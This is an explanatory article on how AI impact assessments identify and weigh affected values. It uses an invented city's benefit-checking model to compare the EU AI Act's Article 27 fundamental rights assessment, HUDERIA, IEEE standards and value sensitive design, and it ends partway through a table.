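# Values affected by AI systems: how impact assessments identify and weigh them

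## What an AI impact assessment is and what counts as a value

An AI impact assessment is a structured inquiry into how an AI system may affect people and society. An organisation usually carries it out before putting the system to use. The practice grew out of older kinds of assessment. Planners assess how a dam or motorway will affect the environment, and companies and public bodies have since assessed effects on society, human rights, privacy and data protection. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from the International Association for Impact Assessment, which requires the inquiry to take place "while there is still an opportunity to modify" the plan or abandon it. An impact assessment consists largely of predictions, unlike an audit, which examines what a system has already done.

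The predictions concern values, which are things people consider good or important in general, such as privacy, equality or health. To judge whether a system is acceptable, assessors have to work out which values it may help or harm, by how much, and what to do when it helps one but harms another. This is difficult because no instrument can measure a loss of privacy, and reasonable people disagree about which values to include.

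### An example: checking benefit applications

An invented city that pays welfare benefits receives 40,000 applications a year, 20,000 from each of two groups of residents, A and B. Errors occur in 4% of group A's applications and 2% of group B's, which makes 800 and 400, or 1,200 in all. The city plans to use a model that flags 2,000 applications a year for a manual check before payment. Of these, 600 contain an error worth 1,500 euros each, 900,000 euros in total. The other 1,400 have no errors, but the check delays their payment by three weeks.

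These figures imply that three flags in ten are correct and that the model misses 600 errors, half of the total. Payment is delayed on about 3.6% of the 38,800 applications without an error, by a total of 4,200 weeks. The figures don't show how the flags divide between the groups. Since errors are twice as common in group A, a model that worked equally well for both groups would still flag a larger share of A's applications than of B's.

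The case is invented but realistic. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main law on AI, gives an application for a public benefit scheme and a hiring decision as two situations in which it may be hard to tell whether an AI system has put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

### Who assesses, when, and in what steps

An assessment can involve both the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the provider may be a software firm, and the deployer is the city. Under most methods, the deployer has the main responsibility, because much of the effect depends on what its staff do with the output. An internal team or an outside body may do the assessment, or one may follow the other. Several of the methods that Stahl and colleagues reviewed include a warning that internal teams have a conflict of interest when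 they judge their employer's project.

An organisation that buys an AI system should assess it before using it and, if possible, before signing the contract. A developer should start the assessment at the beginning of the project. Both should then repeat the assessment, because a system that is harmless with one set of data may cause harm with another.

Methods divide the work differently. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which a European civil-society organisation and Denmark's national human rights institution wrote mainly for public authorities, has five phases. Most methods, however they number the stages, ask for roughly this:

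1. Describe the system: what it does, with which data, at what point in the organisation's work. In the city, the model flags an application, a caseworker checks it, and the payment waits.
2. Find the people it affects. Caseworkers are direct stakeholders, people who use the system. Applicants are indirect stakeholders, people it affects although they do not use it. So are their children, and perhaps their landlords.
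3. List the values at stake. Assessors may start from a fixed list, or ask the people concerned, as in IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for system design. The city's list might include financial security, equal treatment, privacy and careful use of public money.
4. Rate the impacts, usually by how severe and how probable each one is. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's non-binding method for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, contains a scheme for this.
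5. Weigh the impacts against each other. The city has to set 900,000 euros of errors found against 1,400 late payments. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire that turns answers into a score.
6. Decide whether to go ahead, add safeguards or drop the plan. The city could, for instance, pay part of the benefit while the check is under way. The risk that remains after such measures is the residual risk.
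7. Review the assessment once the system is running, and whenever the system or its use changes.

A mistake early in this sequence affects the later steps. If nobody thinks of applicants' children at step 2, nobody will rate how three weeks without money affects them at step 4, and the final weighing will look complete even though it leaves them out.

Steps 4 and 5 also need a baseline. An impact is the difference a system makes, so assessors have to know or guess what would happen without it. Stahl and colleagues cite the criminologist Richard Berk, who in 2017 studied machine-learning forecasts that a parole board used. Berk asked whether the forecasts changed the share of inmates released or the kinds of inmates released, and what happened to arrests afterwards. Because the board had introduced the forecasts gradually, he could compare cases with and without them. The city has no such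 data before it starts. If its existing spot checks already delay some correct payments, only the additional delays count as the model's impact. Berk's approach also works best for countable outcomes, and Stahl and colleagues expect more trouble with broad concepts such as human dignity or social justice.

### Value, right, principle, need, preference, harm

Writers on impact assessment use several words for the things a system may touch, often in the same list. The words mean different things.

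| Term | Meaning | Example in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something people hold to be good or important in general | Financial security |
| Right | A claim that a person has on others; a fundamental right is a value that the law protects as a claim every person has | Protection of personal data, under Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights |
| Principle | A general rule for how to act, usually in the service of a value | Staff should be able to explain why they are checking an application |
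| Need | Something a person cannot go without and still live decently | Money for food and rent |
| Preference | What a particular person would choose | An applicant would rather get a letter than a phone call |
| Harm | A setback that actually befalls someone | A family pays its rent late and owes a fee |

A person can complain to a court when a public body infringes a right, but usually not when it only frustrates a preference. Preferences can also change within a week, unlike the need for food. Harms are events, so the city can count late payments, but it cannot count financial security and has to choose a quantity to stand in for it. A list made up only of harms also tends to miss effects that involve no visible loss. For example, if the model flags an honest applicant and the city still pays on time after a quick check, a register of financial harms would have no entry for the case,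 though the applicant might well object to having been suspected.

The unit that assessors count, such as harms or rights, can change the result of an assessment. A three-week delay is one entry in a list of harms, but in a list of rights it might appear under good administration, under children's rights if the applicant has children, and under non-discrimination if one group is delayed more often than another. An assessor who adds up the entries would then count the one delay three times.

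The way a list of rights is divided can change how much weight each right gets, as the EU's own list shows. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025), a submission from an Irish research centre, identifies 17 fundamental rights in recital 48 of the AI Act's preamble, which correspond to 23 articles of the Charter. The numbers differ because "workers' rights" is one item in the recital and seven articles in the Charter. Assessors who weight each item in the recital equally will give workers' rights one seventeenth of the total, or about 6%. If they weight each article equally instead, the share is seven twenty-thirds, or about 30%, even though they have not judged workers' rights to be more important.

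The results also depend on how assessors count and group people. The 1,400 late payments are 3.5% of all applications and 70% of all flags. Both percentages are correct, but the city's press office and a welfare charity would probably cite different ones. Assessors who compare groups may find that one group bears most of the delays, but they may miss the single household that loses its flat if they look only at group averages.

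### What the early methods had in common

By 2021 there were dozens of methods for assessing AI but no agreement on which to use. Stahl and colleagues carried out the first systematic review of these methods. They searched four academic databases and three web search engines, wrote to 242 organisations active in AI, and sent requests to eight mailing lists. By September 2021 they had collected 181 different documents.

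About three quarters of these were excluded. Some were about using AI for other kinds of assessment, such as environmental ones, and others discussed AI impact assessments without explaining how to do one. That left 43, and closer reading removed five more. The final 38 methods came from universities (16), public bodies (9), civil society organisations (5), companies and industry bodies (5), and standards or professional bodies (3). They ranged from short blog posts to spreadsheets and online surveys.

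The team then sorted passages from all 38 documents by topic, placing 3,975 references under 44 headings. To test whether different readers sorted alike, they compared the lead reader with the others on two documents. They measured agreement with the kappa coefficient, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The values ranged from 0.648 to 0.792, fair to excellent on the scale the team used. The team recognised that the topic counts are less reliable than the descriptions, because a long document that repeats a point adds to the count each time.

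The methods covered much of the same content. Human or fundamental rights were the most frequent topic. Bias, fairness and the misuse of personal data were the most common ethical issues, and about half of the methods referred to legal duties, most often those under the EU's data protection law. Safety and security came up less often, environmental effects even less, and effects on jobs only once or twice. Most methods were built around a questionnaire or checklist. Many called for involving stakeholders, and most included measures to address the problems found. Their developers also agreed that organisations should repeat the assessment.

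The methods differed on almost everything an organisation would need to settle to compare two results. Some covered "AI", others "algorithms" or "automated decision systems", which are not the same set of things. Some produced a numerical score, others a discussion. Only one separated short-term, medium-term and long-term risks. Where a method supplied a grading scale, Stahl and colleagues thought the grades could be highly subjective. Few methods included any penalty for skipping the assessment. Stahl and colleagues also noticed that most of the documents opened with the benefits of AI and presented assessment as a way to secure them. An assessor who starts there may find it hard to conclude that the system should not exist, although impact assessment by definition includes the option of abandoning a plan. They concluded that such assessments are best understood as a means to stimulate reflection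 and discussion.

The review describes AI impact assessments as of 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It examined only instructions, in the form of blank questionnaires, so it offers no evidence on whether organisations that followed them made better decisions.

The fragmentation has since eased somewhat. In May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard that gives a common outline for AI system impact assessments. One part covers the process: when to assess, who is responsible, who approves the result, and how the work fits with the organisation's existing risk management. The other covers the record, which should describe the system and its data, the setting in which people will use it, the parties it affects, and its foreseeable benefits and harms, including harms from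 failure and foreseeable misuse. The standard offers guidance rather than requirements, and organisations set their own scales for grading impacts, so two cities could both follow it, study the same model and grade a three-week delay differently.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made one kind of assessment compulsory, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The Commission's first draft of the AI Act did not contain this duty, and the European Parliament introduced it in June 2023, according to *Zooming in on AI*, a series on the Act by the law firm A&O Shearman. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) traces the origins of the FRIA and proposes elements for a model template.

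The duty applies only to some deployers. Under the official text, which the Commission publishes in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, it covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, when they use a system from the Act's list of high-risk applications (other than critical infrastructure). It also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private company that sorts job applications with AI is also using a high-risk system, but it doesn't have to make this assessment unless it provides public services. The city does have to make one, because it is a public body and the high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits.

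The assessment has six required parts. The city might fill them in as follows.

| Part | What the deployer must set out | The city's entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system | Selecting applications for a manual check before payment |
| (b) | The period and frequency of use | All year, on 40,000 applications |
| (c) | The categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect | Applicants in groups A and B, and their households |
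| (d) | The specific risks of harm to those people | Late payment of 1,400 correct applications a year, perhaps unevenly between the groups |
| (e) | How human oversight will work | A caseworker examines every flagged application |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Emergency payments, a responsible manager, a complaints desk |

Of the seven steps, this assessment covers the description, the affected people and the safeguards well, but the later steps only thinly. The form has no entry for the 900,000 euros of errors found, so nothing in it requires the city to weigh them against the delays. Although it is called a fundamental rights assessment, part (d) covers risks of harm to groups of people, and the city could complete the assessment without naming any right.

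Lewis and colleagues read the duty more broadly. They point out that older assessments covered one right or a group of related ones, such as data protection or gender equality, while Article 27 presumably calls for a review of every right that a system may affect. Their preliminary estimate is that the Act could concern all the substantive rights in the Charter's first 50 articles. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) likewise argue that AI affects rights beyond the 23 that the legislators identified. Lewis and colleagues also consider the methods for finding and assessing risks to rights immature, which makes such a broad duty hard to fulfil.

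Deployers have to comply from 2 December 2027. This date comes from an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave organisations more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duty applies to the first use of a system. A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider, and must update the information when it goes out of date. It also has to notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI products, of the results. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a deployer that has already made a data protection impact assessment refer to it or copy the relevant parts. This saves work, but a deployer that copies freely may cover privacy thoroughly and everything else only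 briefly.

### The draft template

Article 27 also requires the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, to write a questionnaire for deployers. The draft came out on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Commission's announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, describes questions that follow the structure of Article 27(1) and a notice that explains, among other things, who must assess, when, and how the deployer's duties relate to the provider's. Deployers will have to use the final template, which the Commission will offer as an online tool.

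The Commission does not say in its announcement whether deployers must rate or rank impacts. It mentions no severity scale, score or order of priority among rights, and Article 27(1) contains none that the questions could follow. Deployers can still hardly avoid some judgement of size, because Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A city that reports a "risk" of late payment therefore implies something about both, though it need not put either on a scale. Ranking has less basis in the text, because no part of Article 27(1) involves comparing one right with another.

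*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a research-ethics note for the Commission that is not official EU guidance, includes a rating method for applicants for EU research money. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), applicants rate likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, without numerical scores. National authorities might also ask for more than the template does. According to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis of deployers' duties, Article 27 is a minimum standard, and member states may require stricter scrutiny before a public body starts using a system.

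The draft may still change, as it is open for consultation until 15 January 2027. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked the Commission for meaningful public consultation on the template and for guidance on conducting the assessments. The AI Office has also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and they can volunteer until 4 December 2026.

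## Starting from a fixed list of rights, principles or needs

The simplest way to find the values at stake is to go through an existing list. For each entry, the assessor asks whether the system affects it, for whom, and by what route, meaning the chain of events that leads from the system to the person. In the benefits example, a note that reads "Privacy: yes" is of little use to the city, but one that reads "the model processes data on all 40,000 applications, including the 38,000 it never flags" helps the city see whom to consult and where to add a safeguard. If the assessor finds no route, recording why lets a colleague disagree later.

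### Rights: the EU Charter and HUDERIA

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is the obvious list for an assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act. It groups rights under six headings: dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice. But its drafters were not thinking of software. Article 34, on social security and social assistance, does not indicate how a model that selects benefit applications for checking might affect that right.

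The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) gives more help. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. HUDERIA begins with a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), which includes two lists. Resource E lists 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity and privacy to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Each has a short description, examples of risks from AI, and references to the relevant articles of the Charter and other human rights treaties. Resource F divides six sectors into 35 fields of activity and lists the areas of concern that may matter in each field.

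The city would start with Resource F, where the provision of public benefits comes under "family life and social care". That row refers to seven areas. One of them, health and social security, has an entry in Resource E that fits the city's plan closely: it mentions AI that detects incorrectly paid benefits, and warns that mistakes can be severe and often affect vulnerable people. The assessor then checks how close the system is to a decision about people. The model does not refuse anyone, but it determines whose payment has to wait, so it is close enough. Going through the seven areas might produce this:

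| Area of concern | Whom the model affects | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and mental integrity, dignity | Applicants behind the 1,400 correct applications that the model flags | The city treats them as suspects, and weeks without money may cause distress |
| Privacy and data protection | All applicants | The model processes 40,000 applications to select 2,000 |
| Equality and non-discrimination | Group A | The model is likely to flag a larger share of A's applications, because they contain more errors |
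| Thought, conscience and religion | Probably nobody | None, unless the data reveal an applicant's religion |
| Property | Applicants whose correct payment is late | The city holds back money that it owes them |
| Health and social security | The same applicants | Support arrives three weeks after they need it |
| Children | Children in those households | The family has less money for food and rent |

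The row for public benefits is a good start, but it omits two relevant areas, the administration of justice and the rule of law. In Resource E, only these areas refer to the Charter's rights to good administration (Article 41) and to an effective remedy (Article 47). A city that relied on Resource F alone might never consider whether applicants find out why their payment is late, or how they can complain. But if the city added both areas, a single missing complaints procedure would appear twice, because Resource E lists the same four Charter articles for each. Data protection overlaps even more, since Article 8 of the Charter appears under privacy, labour, health and social security, and children. Anyone who judges how serious a system is by counting entries will therefore count the same problem more than once, as happened with the three-week delay.

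The row also omits labour, although the model changes the work of the caseworkers. A separate COBRA question fills this gap by covering the rights of the people who operate a system, who may suffer from surveillance, stress or a loss of professional autonomy. Other rows in Resource F list even fewer areas. The row for energy management lists only equality and omits the environment. The Council of Europe describes both lists as illustrative and recommends reviewing Resource F regularly. It therefore seems safer to go through all 17 areas and use Resource F only to decide where to look first.

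### Principles: the SUM values

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal for HUDERIA. In its 2019 guidance for the public sector, it introduced a much shorter list for British civil servants, called the SUM values because they are meant to "support, underwrite and motivate" responsible innovation. The four values are to respect the dignity of individuals, connect with each other openly and inclusively, care for the wellbeing of all, and protect social values, justice and the public interest. Each is an instruction on how to act, so they are closer to principles than to values.

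In *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) base a stakeholder impact assessment on the SUM values. A project team carries out the assessment when designing the system, then revisits it after training and testing the model and while the system is in use. They present the four values as a starting point for discussion rather than a complete list of moral concerns. They also intend the assessment to accompany the data protection and equality assessments that the law requires, which they think cover only part of what a system may do.

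The city could place nearly all its concerns under the four headings. "Respect" would cover whether applicants learn why the city is checking them, and "connect" whether the model replaces a conversation with a caseworker. "Care" would cover the three weeks without money. "Protect" would cover both an uneven burden on group A and the 900,000 euros of errors found, for which HUDERIA has no obvious entry. But headings this broad do little to remind assessors of what they have missed. An assessor who has forgotten the applicants' children will probably not think of them on reading "care", whereas HUDERIA has an entry for children.

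The template that goes with the SUM values is more specific. The team has to consider whether AI is the right tool, given the existing processes, data and resources. It also has to judge whether the target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict, is a fair and widely acceptable definition of the outcome. In the city's case, a model that learns to predict "contains an error" would treat an honest mistake like a lie, while one that learns to predict fraud would depend on the city's past decisions about whom to accuse. An assessor who had only a list of rights could easily overlook the choice of target variable.

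Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Separating facts and evaluation*, doubt that general principles give enough guidance, because the same principle can matter a great deal in one setting and hardly at all in another. They argue that a model whose workings nobody can explain may be acceptable for recommending advertisements, but that the same opacity could be a conclusive reason for a bank to reject it. On this view, assessors need to know what a field is for before they can tell which principles matter there.

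### Wellbeing and capabilities

Other lists start from how people's lives are going. IEEE 7010 is a "recommended practice" on AI and wellbeing from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional association. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the working group behind it, explain in *IEEE 7010* that a recommended practice is stronger than a guide but less strict than a full standard. They count twelve wellbeing domains but name only eleven: affect (people's moods and emotions), community, culture, education, economy, environment, health, human settlements, government, psychological wellbeing and work.

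An organisation first answers five questions internally. It describes the system, the need it meets, its intended and unintended users, the other people it may affect, and its likely good and bad impacts. It then talks to users and other affected people, using the domains as prompts. For a school product, these people would include pupils, teachers, parents and administrators. The aim is to get from a broad domain to a particular effect. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) gives the example of a developer who identifies the environment as a concern and then an increase in air pollution as a possible impact. The organisation then chooses indicators for the effects it has found.

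In the city's case, "human settlements" might prompt assessors to consider the risk that a family falls behind on its rent, and "government" might prompt them to consider applicants' trust in the administration. "Affect" would add the unease of an honest applicant whom the model flags, even if the payment arrives on time.

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* contrasts this breadth with approaches that deal mostly with bias and transparency. Yet neither privacy nor equal treatment is among the eleven named domains, so an assessor has to fit them in elsewhere. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, try to connect the two approaches by suggesting how a wellbeing assessment could monitor eight themes that an earlier review had found across 36 documents on AI principles. Their example is an invented company whose AI assistant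 suggests games and reading to parents. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families but worries that parents will spend less time with their children. For privacy, it could track whether users know which data the assistant collects. This is useful to know, but people can lack privacy even when they have that knowledge. A benefit applicant, for example, may know exactly what the city collects and have no way to refuse. Havrda and Rakova propose their method as a supplement to other approaches, which seems right.

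A further kind of list comes from the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is a real freedom, something a person has the means and ability to do or be, whether or not they make use of it. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, adapt the approach for AI with a list of twelve:

- a full life, bodily health and bodily integrity;
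- imagination and thought, sensation, and emotion;
- practical reason, meaning the ability to plan one's own life;
- affiliation, which includes dignity and freedom from discrimination;
- living with care for other species, and play;
- control over one's political and material conditions;
- a healthy natural environment, which is their own addition.

Assessing capabilities can identify losses that people do not feel. An applicant with a patient landlord may stay cheerful through the three weeks, so a survey of moods would not detect a problem, but she still has less control over her material conditions than before.

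Twelve broad capabilities are a lot to assess, so Jenkins and Nericcio recommend selecting those that fit the goals of the field where the system will work. In medicine, these might concern length and quality of life, and in criminal justice, political liberty and access to jobs. This builds on the 2022 paper by Jenkins and colleagues, who distinguish a field's goals from its values. A teacher's goal may be to interest her pupils in a subject, while honesty is a value that rules out some ways of doing so. Jenkins and colleagues suggest finding a field's goals by asking practitioners why they chose it and outsiders what they expect from it.

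Their best example is parole. Even if an algorithm could predict perfectly which prisoners would reoffend, many people would be uneasy about using it. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that this is because parole exists mainly to rehabilitate prisoners and return them to society. A risk score can draw the parole board's attention away from that purpose. Similarly, if the city's benefits office exists to get money to people who qualify, even a perfect error detector could shift caseworkers from helping applicants to policing them.

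At the group's first workshop, which brought together 52 researchers and practitioners in November 2020, one participant objected that people have goals and domains do not. The reply was that experienced practitioners can usually describe the purpose of their work in a way that most colleagues accept. That is plausible for medicine but less so for welfare, where people have long disagreed about whether the purpose is to relieve poverty or to get claimants into work. The purpose chosen affects what the assessor examines. A city that defines its goal as "paying the correct amount" would probably select control over material conditions and drop affiliation, which includes dignity and protection from discrimination. Jenkins and Nericcio acknowledge that how one separates domains has consequences. Their selection step makes the list manageable, but it also allows assessors to overlook some of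 the values that the list should remind them to consider.

### Public interest and sustainability

The Impact-AI method in *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) begins with what a project is supposed to achieve for society. It is designed mainly for projects that promise "AI for good", such as those that track endangered animals, though auditors can use it for other systems. Two campaigning organisations, Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, helped develop it.

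The method combines the public interest with sustainability. Züger and colleagues break the public interest down into five criteria. A project should justify publicly why it uses AI and why this works better than the alternatives. It should also promote equality, give affected people a say in its design, have adequate technical safeguards, and let outsiders check that it works as intended. Sustainability has environmental, social and economic dimensions. The method ranks the environment first, society second and the economy third, on the grounds that society and the economy depend on nature.

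Auditors interview the project's organisational lead and its technical lead at least twice each, covering 68 topics and 218 questions in total. They then rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-step colour scale from green to red. For the city, the questions would add matters that a list of rights barely covers, such as energy use or whether other cities could reuse the model. The required comparison with alternatives may be the most valuable addition, because a clearer application form might prevent many of the errors without delaying anyone's payment.

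Impact-AI is an audit of systems already in use, so before launch the city could use its questions but would have no results to rate. The four core interviews are with people who run the project, and auditors speak to users or affected people only where they think it necessary. Züger and colleagues examine whether a project follows procedures that make it more likely to serve the public interest, but they do not claim to verify that it does. A green rating for participation therefore means that people had a say, but doesn't show whether they were better off afterwards. When they wrote the paper, they had done two audits and planned to audit 15 projects. They had not yet written the best-case and worst-case scenarios meant to help different auditors give similar ratings.

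### A circle of supporting and opposing values

An assessor who works through a list entry by entry can miss how the entries affect each other. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues therefore arranged eleven values, in four groups, around a circle in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022). They took the idea from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who placed ten basic personal values in a circle where neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values compete.

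| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Privacy, security, performance | Openness |
| Openness | Transparency, explainability | Conservation |
| Universalism | Respect for public interest, fairness, non-discrimination | Individual empowerment |
| Individual empowerment | Contestability, human control, human agency | Universalism |

Privacy is next to security because both protect sensitive information, and opposite explainability because the two can conflict. Suppose a hypothetical life insurer wants to explain to applicants why its model rejected them. Some explanation methods compare the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical records. The city would face the same problem if it explained a flag by pointing to similar earlier cases.

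After choosing the relevant values, assessors break each one down into criteria. Privacy has six, including consent and the right to have data erased. Assessors then decide how to show that the system meets each criterion, whether by a number, a working practice or a document. They also bring in developers, auditors, experts in the field and the people the system makes decisions about. Yurrita and colleagues want these groups to negotiate conflicts between values, because the circle shows where two values may clash but not which should take priority.

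The circle is a good reason to look for conflicts between opposite values, but it does not show every conflict, so an assessment that uses it also needs to look for others. Yurrita and colleagues developed the circle from a review of documents on AI ethics, so the positions reflect their reading of those documents and not a measurement of how often values conflict. The circle does not show the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which Jenkins and colleagues call well recognised, because it places performance under conservation and fairness under universalism, which are not opposites. Conflicts can also arise within a single value. Yurrita and colleagues note that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. Suppose that the city's model flagged 1,000 applications in each group and found half of the errors in both, 400 in A and 200 in B. The number of flags would be equal, but 600 correct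 applications would be late in group A and 800 in group B.

### Whether the list should consist of rights

Mantelero favours fundamental rights as the basis of assessment. They have legal force, so an organisation cannot drop one because it is inconvenient, and settled case law helps establish what each right covers. In his 2026 note for researchers, he asks separately whether an AI system fits the ethical values of the groups where it operates and whether it respects the rights of the individuals it affects. The answers may differ. For example, most of the city's residents might welcome strict checks on benefits, but an applicant in group A has a right to equal treatment whatever the majority thinks.

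Rights can also cover concerns that seem purely ethical. Mantelero gives the example of a companion robot that talks with schoolchildren and may pass on certain values to them. He links this concern to the right to education, the rights of the child, freedom of thought, and cultural, religious and linguistic diversity.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, reply that technology puts more values at stake than there are established human rights. They mention beauty, human control and transparency. They do not think a list of needs would solve the problem, because many users do not experience a loss of privacy or freedom as an unmet need. Beauty is their clearest example, because the law already covers parts of the other two. Article 27 of the AI Act obliges deployers to describe human oversight, and Article 42 of the Charter gives access to the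 documents of EU institutions. Neither provision creates a general right to human control or transparency, however, so the objection holds.

Someone who starts from a list of rights still has to work out what those rights require of a system that no court has considered. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. The evidence is limited to 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. But it suggests that settling a list in law does not by itself enable people to use it. Lewis and colleagues add that the AI Act leaves unclear how to balance innovation against rights. A service can also respect every right and still be needlessly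 confusing or unpleasant.

Assessors who work from values have to decide which ones count and who makes that decision. Spiekermann and Winkler describe values as changing with context and grasped mainly through emotional intuition. Two teams could therefore find different values at stake in the same system, and a provider could emphasise those on which its product does well. An applicant who disagrees with the choice usually can't challenge it in court.

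The two positions are compatible in practice. Mantelero advises on how to combine a rights assessment with an ethics assessment, and Spiekermann and Winkler accept that human rights correspond to things of value. Either way, the city has to respect the Charter when it applies EU law, so it makes sense to start with the Charter and then look for values that it does not contain.

### What lists miss

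Most entries on these lists concern something an individual can lose. Harms that build up across many people or organisations are harder to fit under these entries. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that Article 27 does not require a rights assessment for every cloud contract, data-centre investment or model partnership. It recommends that organisations record their dependencies and exit options before deployment, and monitor workload, resource use and complaints afterwards.

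If 50 cities bought the same benefits model with the same flaw, each would see only its own late payments, and no single assessment would show that a family could not escape the flaw by moving to another of those cities. If residents heard about the checks and stopped applying for benefits they could have received, the model would never flag them, so they would not appear among the 1,400. HUDERIA's areas on democracy and the rule of law leave some room for such effects, but the row for public benefits includes neither.

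Benefits are easy to miss for the simpler reason that an assessor going through "areas of concern" is looking for harms. In a footnote, the Council of Europe advises assessors to record positive impacts too, because systems that produce them can also be biased. Following this advice, the city would ask who gains from the model, but the 900,000 euros would still not fit naturally into any of the 17 areas. IEEE 7010 and Impact-AI deal with positive effects more directly. Leaving out benefits matters because a register that contains only harms makes any system look worse than having no system.

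Finally, the people who write a general list cannot know what matters in a particular office. The city's caseworkers may have a habit of phoning applicants before they withhold a payment. Applicants may value the chance to explain themselves to someone who knows their situation, and caseworkers may consider the call the best part of the job. If the model's flag now stops the payment automatically, these calls end. An assessor working from any of these lists would have little reason to record that loss, but an applicant or a caseworker could quickly point it out.

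## Asking affected people which values are at stake

Assessors can also start without a list of values. They describe the planned system to people it may affect, ask what those people hope for and fear, and work out which values lie behind the answers. This is called value elicitation. In the city, an applicant might explain that a late benefit costs her money as well as making her wait, because her bank charges a fee for every direct debit that fails.

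People's answers to such questions don't come sorted by value. One applicant talks about rent and another about being treated like a thief, and each remark may involve several values. Researchers have therefore developed procedures for asking the questions and sorting the answers. The most prominent tradition is value sensitive design.

### From value sensitive design to IEEE 7000

Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing value sensitive design in the 1990s. They wanted designers to think about human values from the start of a project and to consider others besides the users. The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders comes from their work. Indirect stakeholders can include neighbourhoods, future generations, animals and sacred places, so someone else has to speak for some of them.

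Designers in this tradition move back and forth between three kinds of investigation:

- **Conceptual:** They establish whom the system affects and what each value means in this case. The city, for instance, would have to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness.
- **Empirical:** They interview, survey or observe the people concerned. The city could talk to applicants whose payments were late after earlier spot checks.
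- **Technical:** They examine how features of the system help or hinder the values. A flag that stops a payment automatically affects applicants very differently from one that puts a note in the file while the money goes out.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, credit value sensitive design with more than 200 case studies but criticise it for lacking a step-by-step process that a company could follow from a value to a system feature. Other critics object that it doesn't commit designers to any ethical theory, so designers cannot tell a moral value from a mere preference. Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann take up this objection in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022). For example, an applicant may want both a friendlier colour scheme and a chance to explain herself before her payment stops. A designer who only records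 wishes has no reason to treat the chance to explain as more important than the colours.

Spiekermann's answer is value-based engineering, which adds questions from three ethical theories and a fixed order of steps. The standard IEEE 7000-2021 came from the same work. IEEE approved it in June 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), part 7000. It is voluntary and covers all kinds of products and services, including AI systems. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group that wrote it and Winkler was a member, so much of the published evidence on the method comes from people who helped create it.

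### The procedure

Before asking anyone, the team describes the system and the setting where people will use it, if possible after a visit. It also imagines the system in wide use, because some effects appear only then. A benefits model that one city tries for a month will hardly change how residents see the welfare office, but one that runs for ten years might.

The team then chooses whom to ask. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* calls for a broad group of direct and indirect stakeholders, including critics of the system and organisations that speak for minorities. The team should consider people's motives, power and knowledge, and whether they can legitimately speak for others. Spiekermann and Winkler borrow rules for the discussion from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: everyone may take part on equal terms, question any claim, and express attitudes and needs freely. For the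 city, this would mean inviting caseworkers, applicants from both groups and a debt-advice charity, and preventing the head of the benefits office from dominating the meeting.

Everyone then answers three questions. The wording varies a little between publications, but the substance is the same.

| Theory | What it judges by | Question | Possible answer in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
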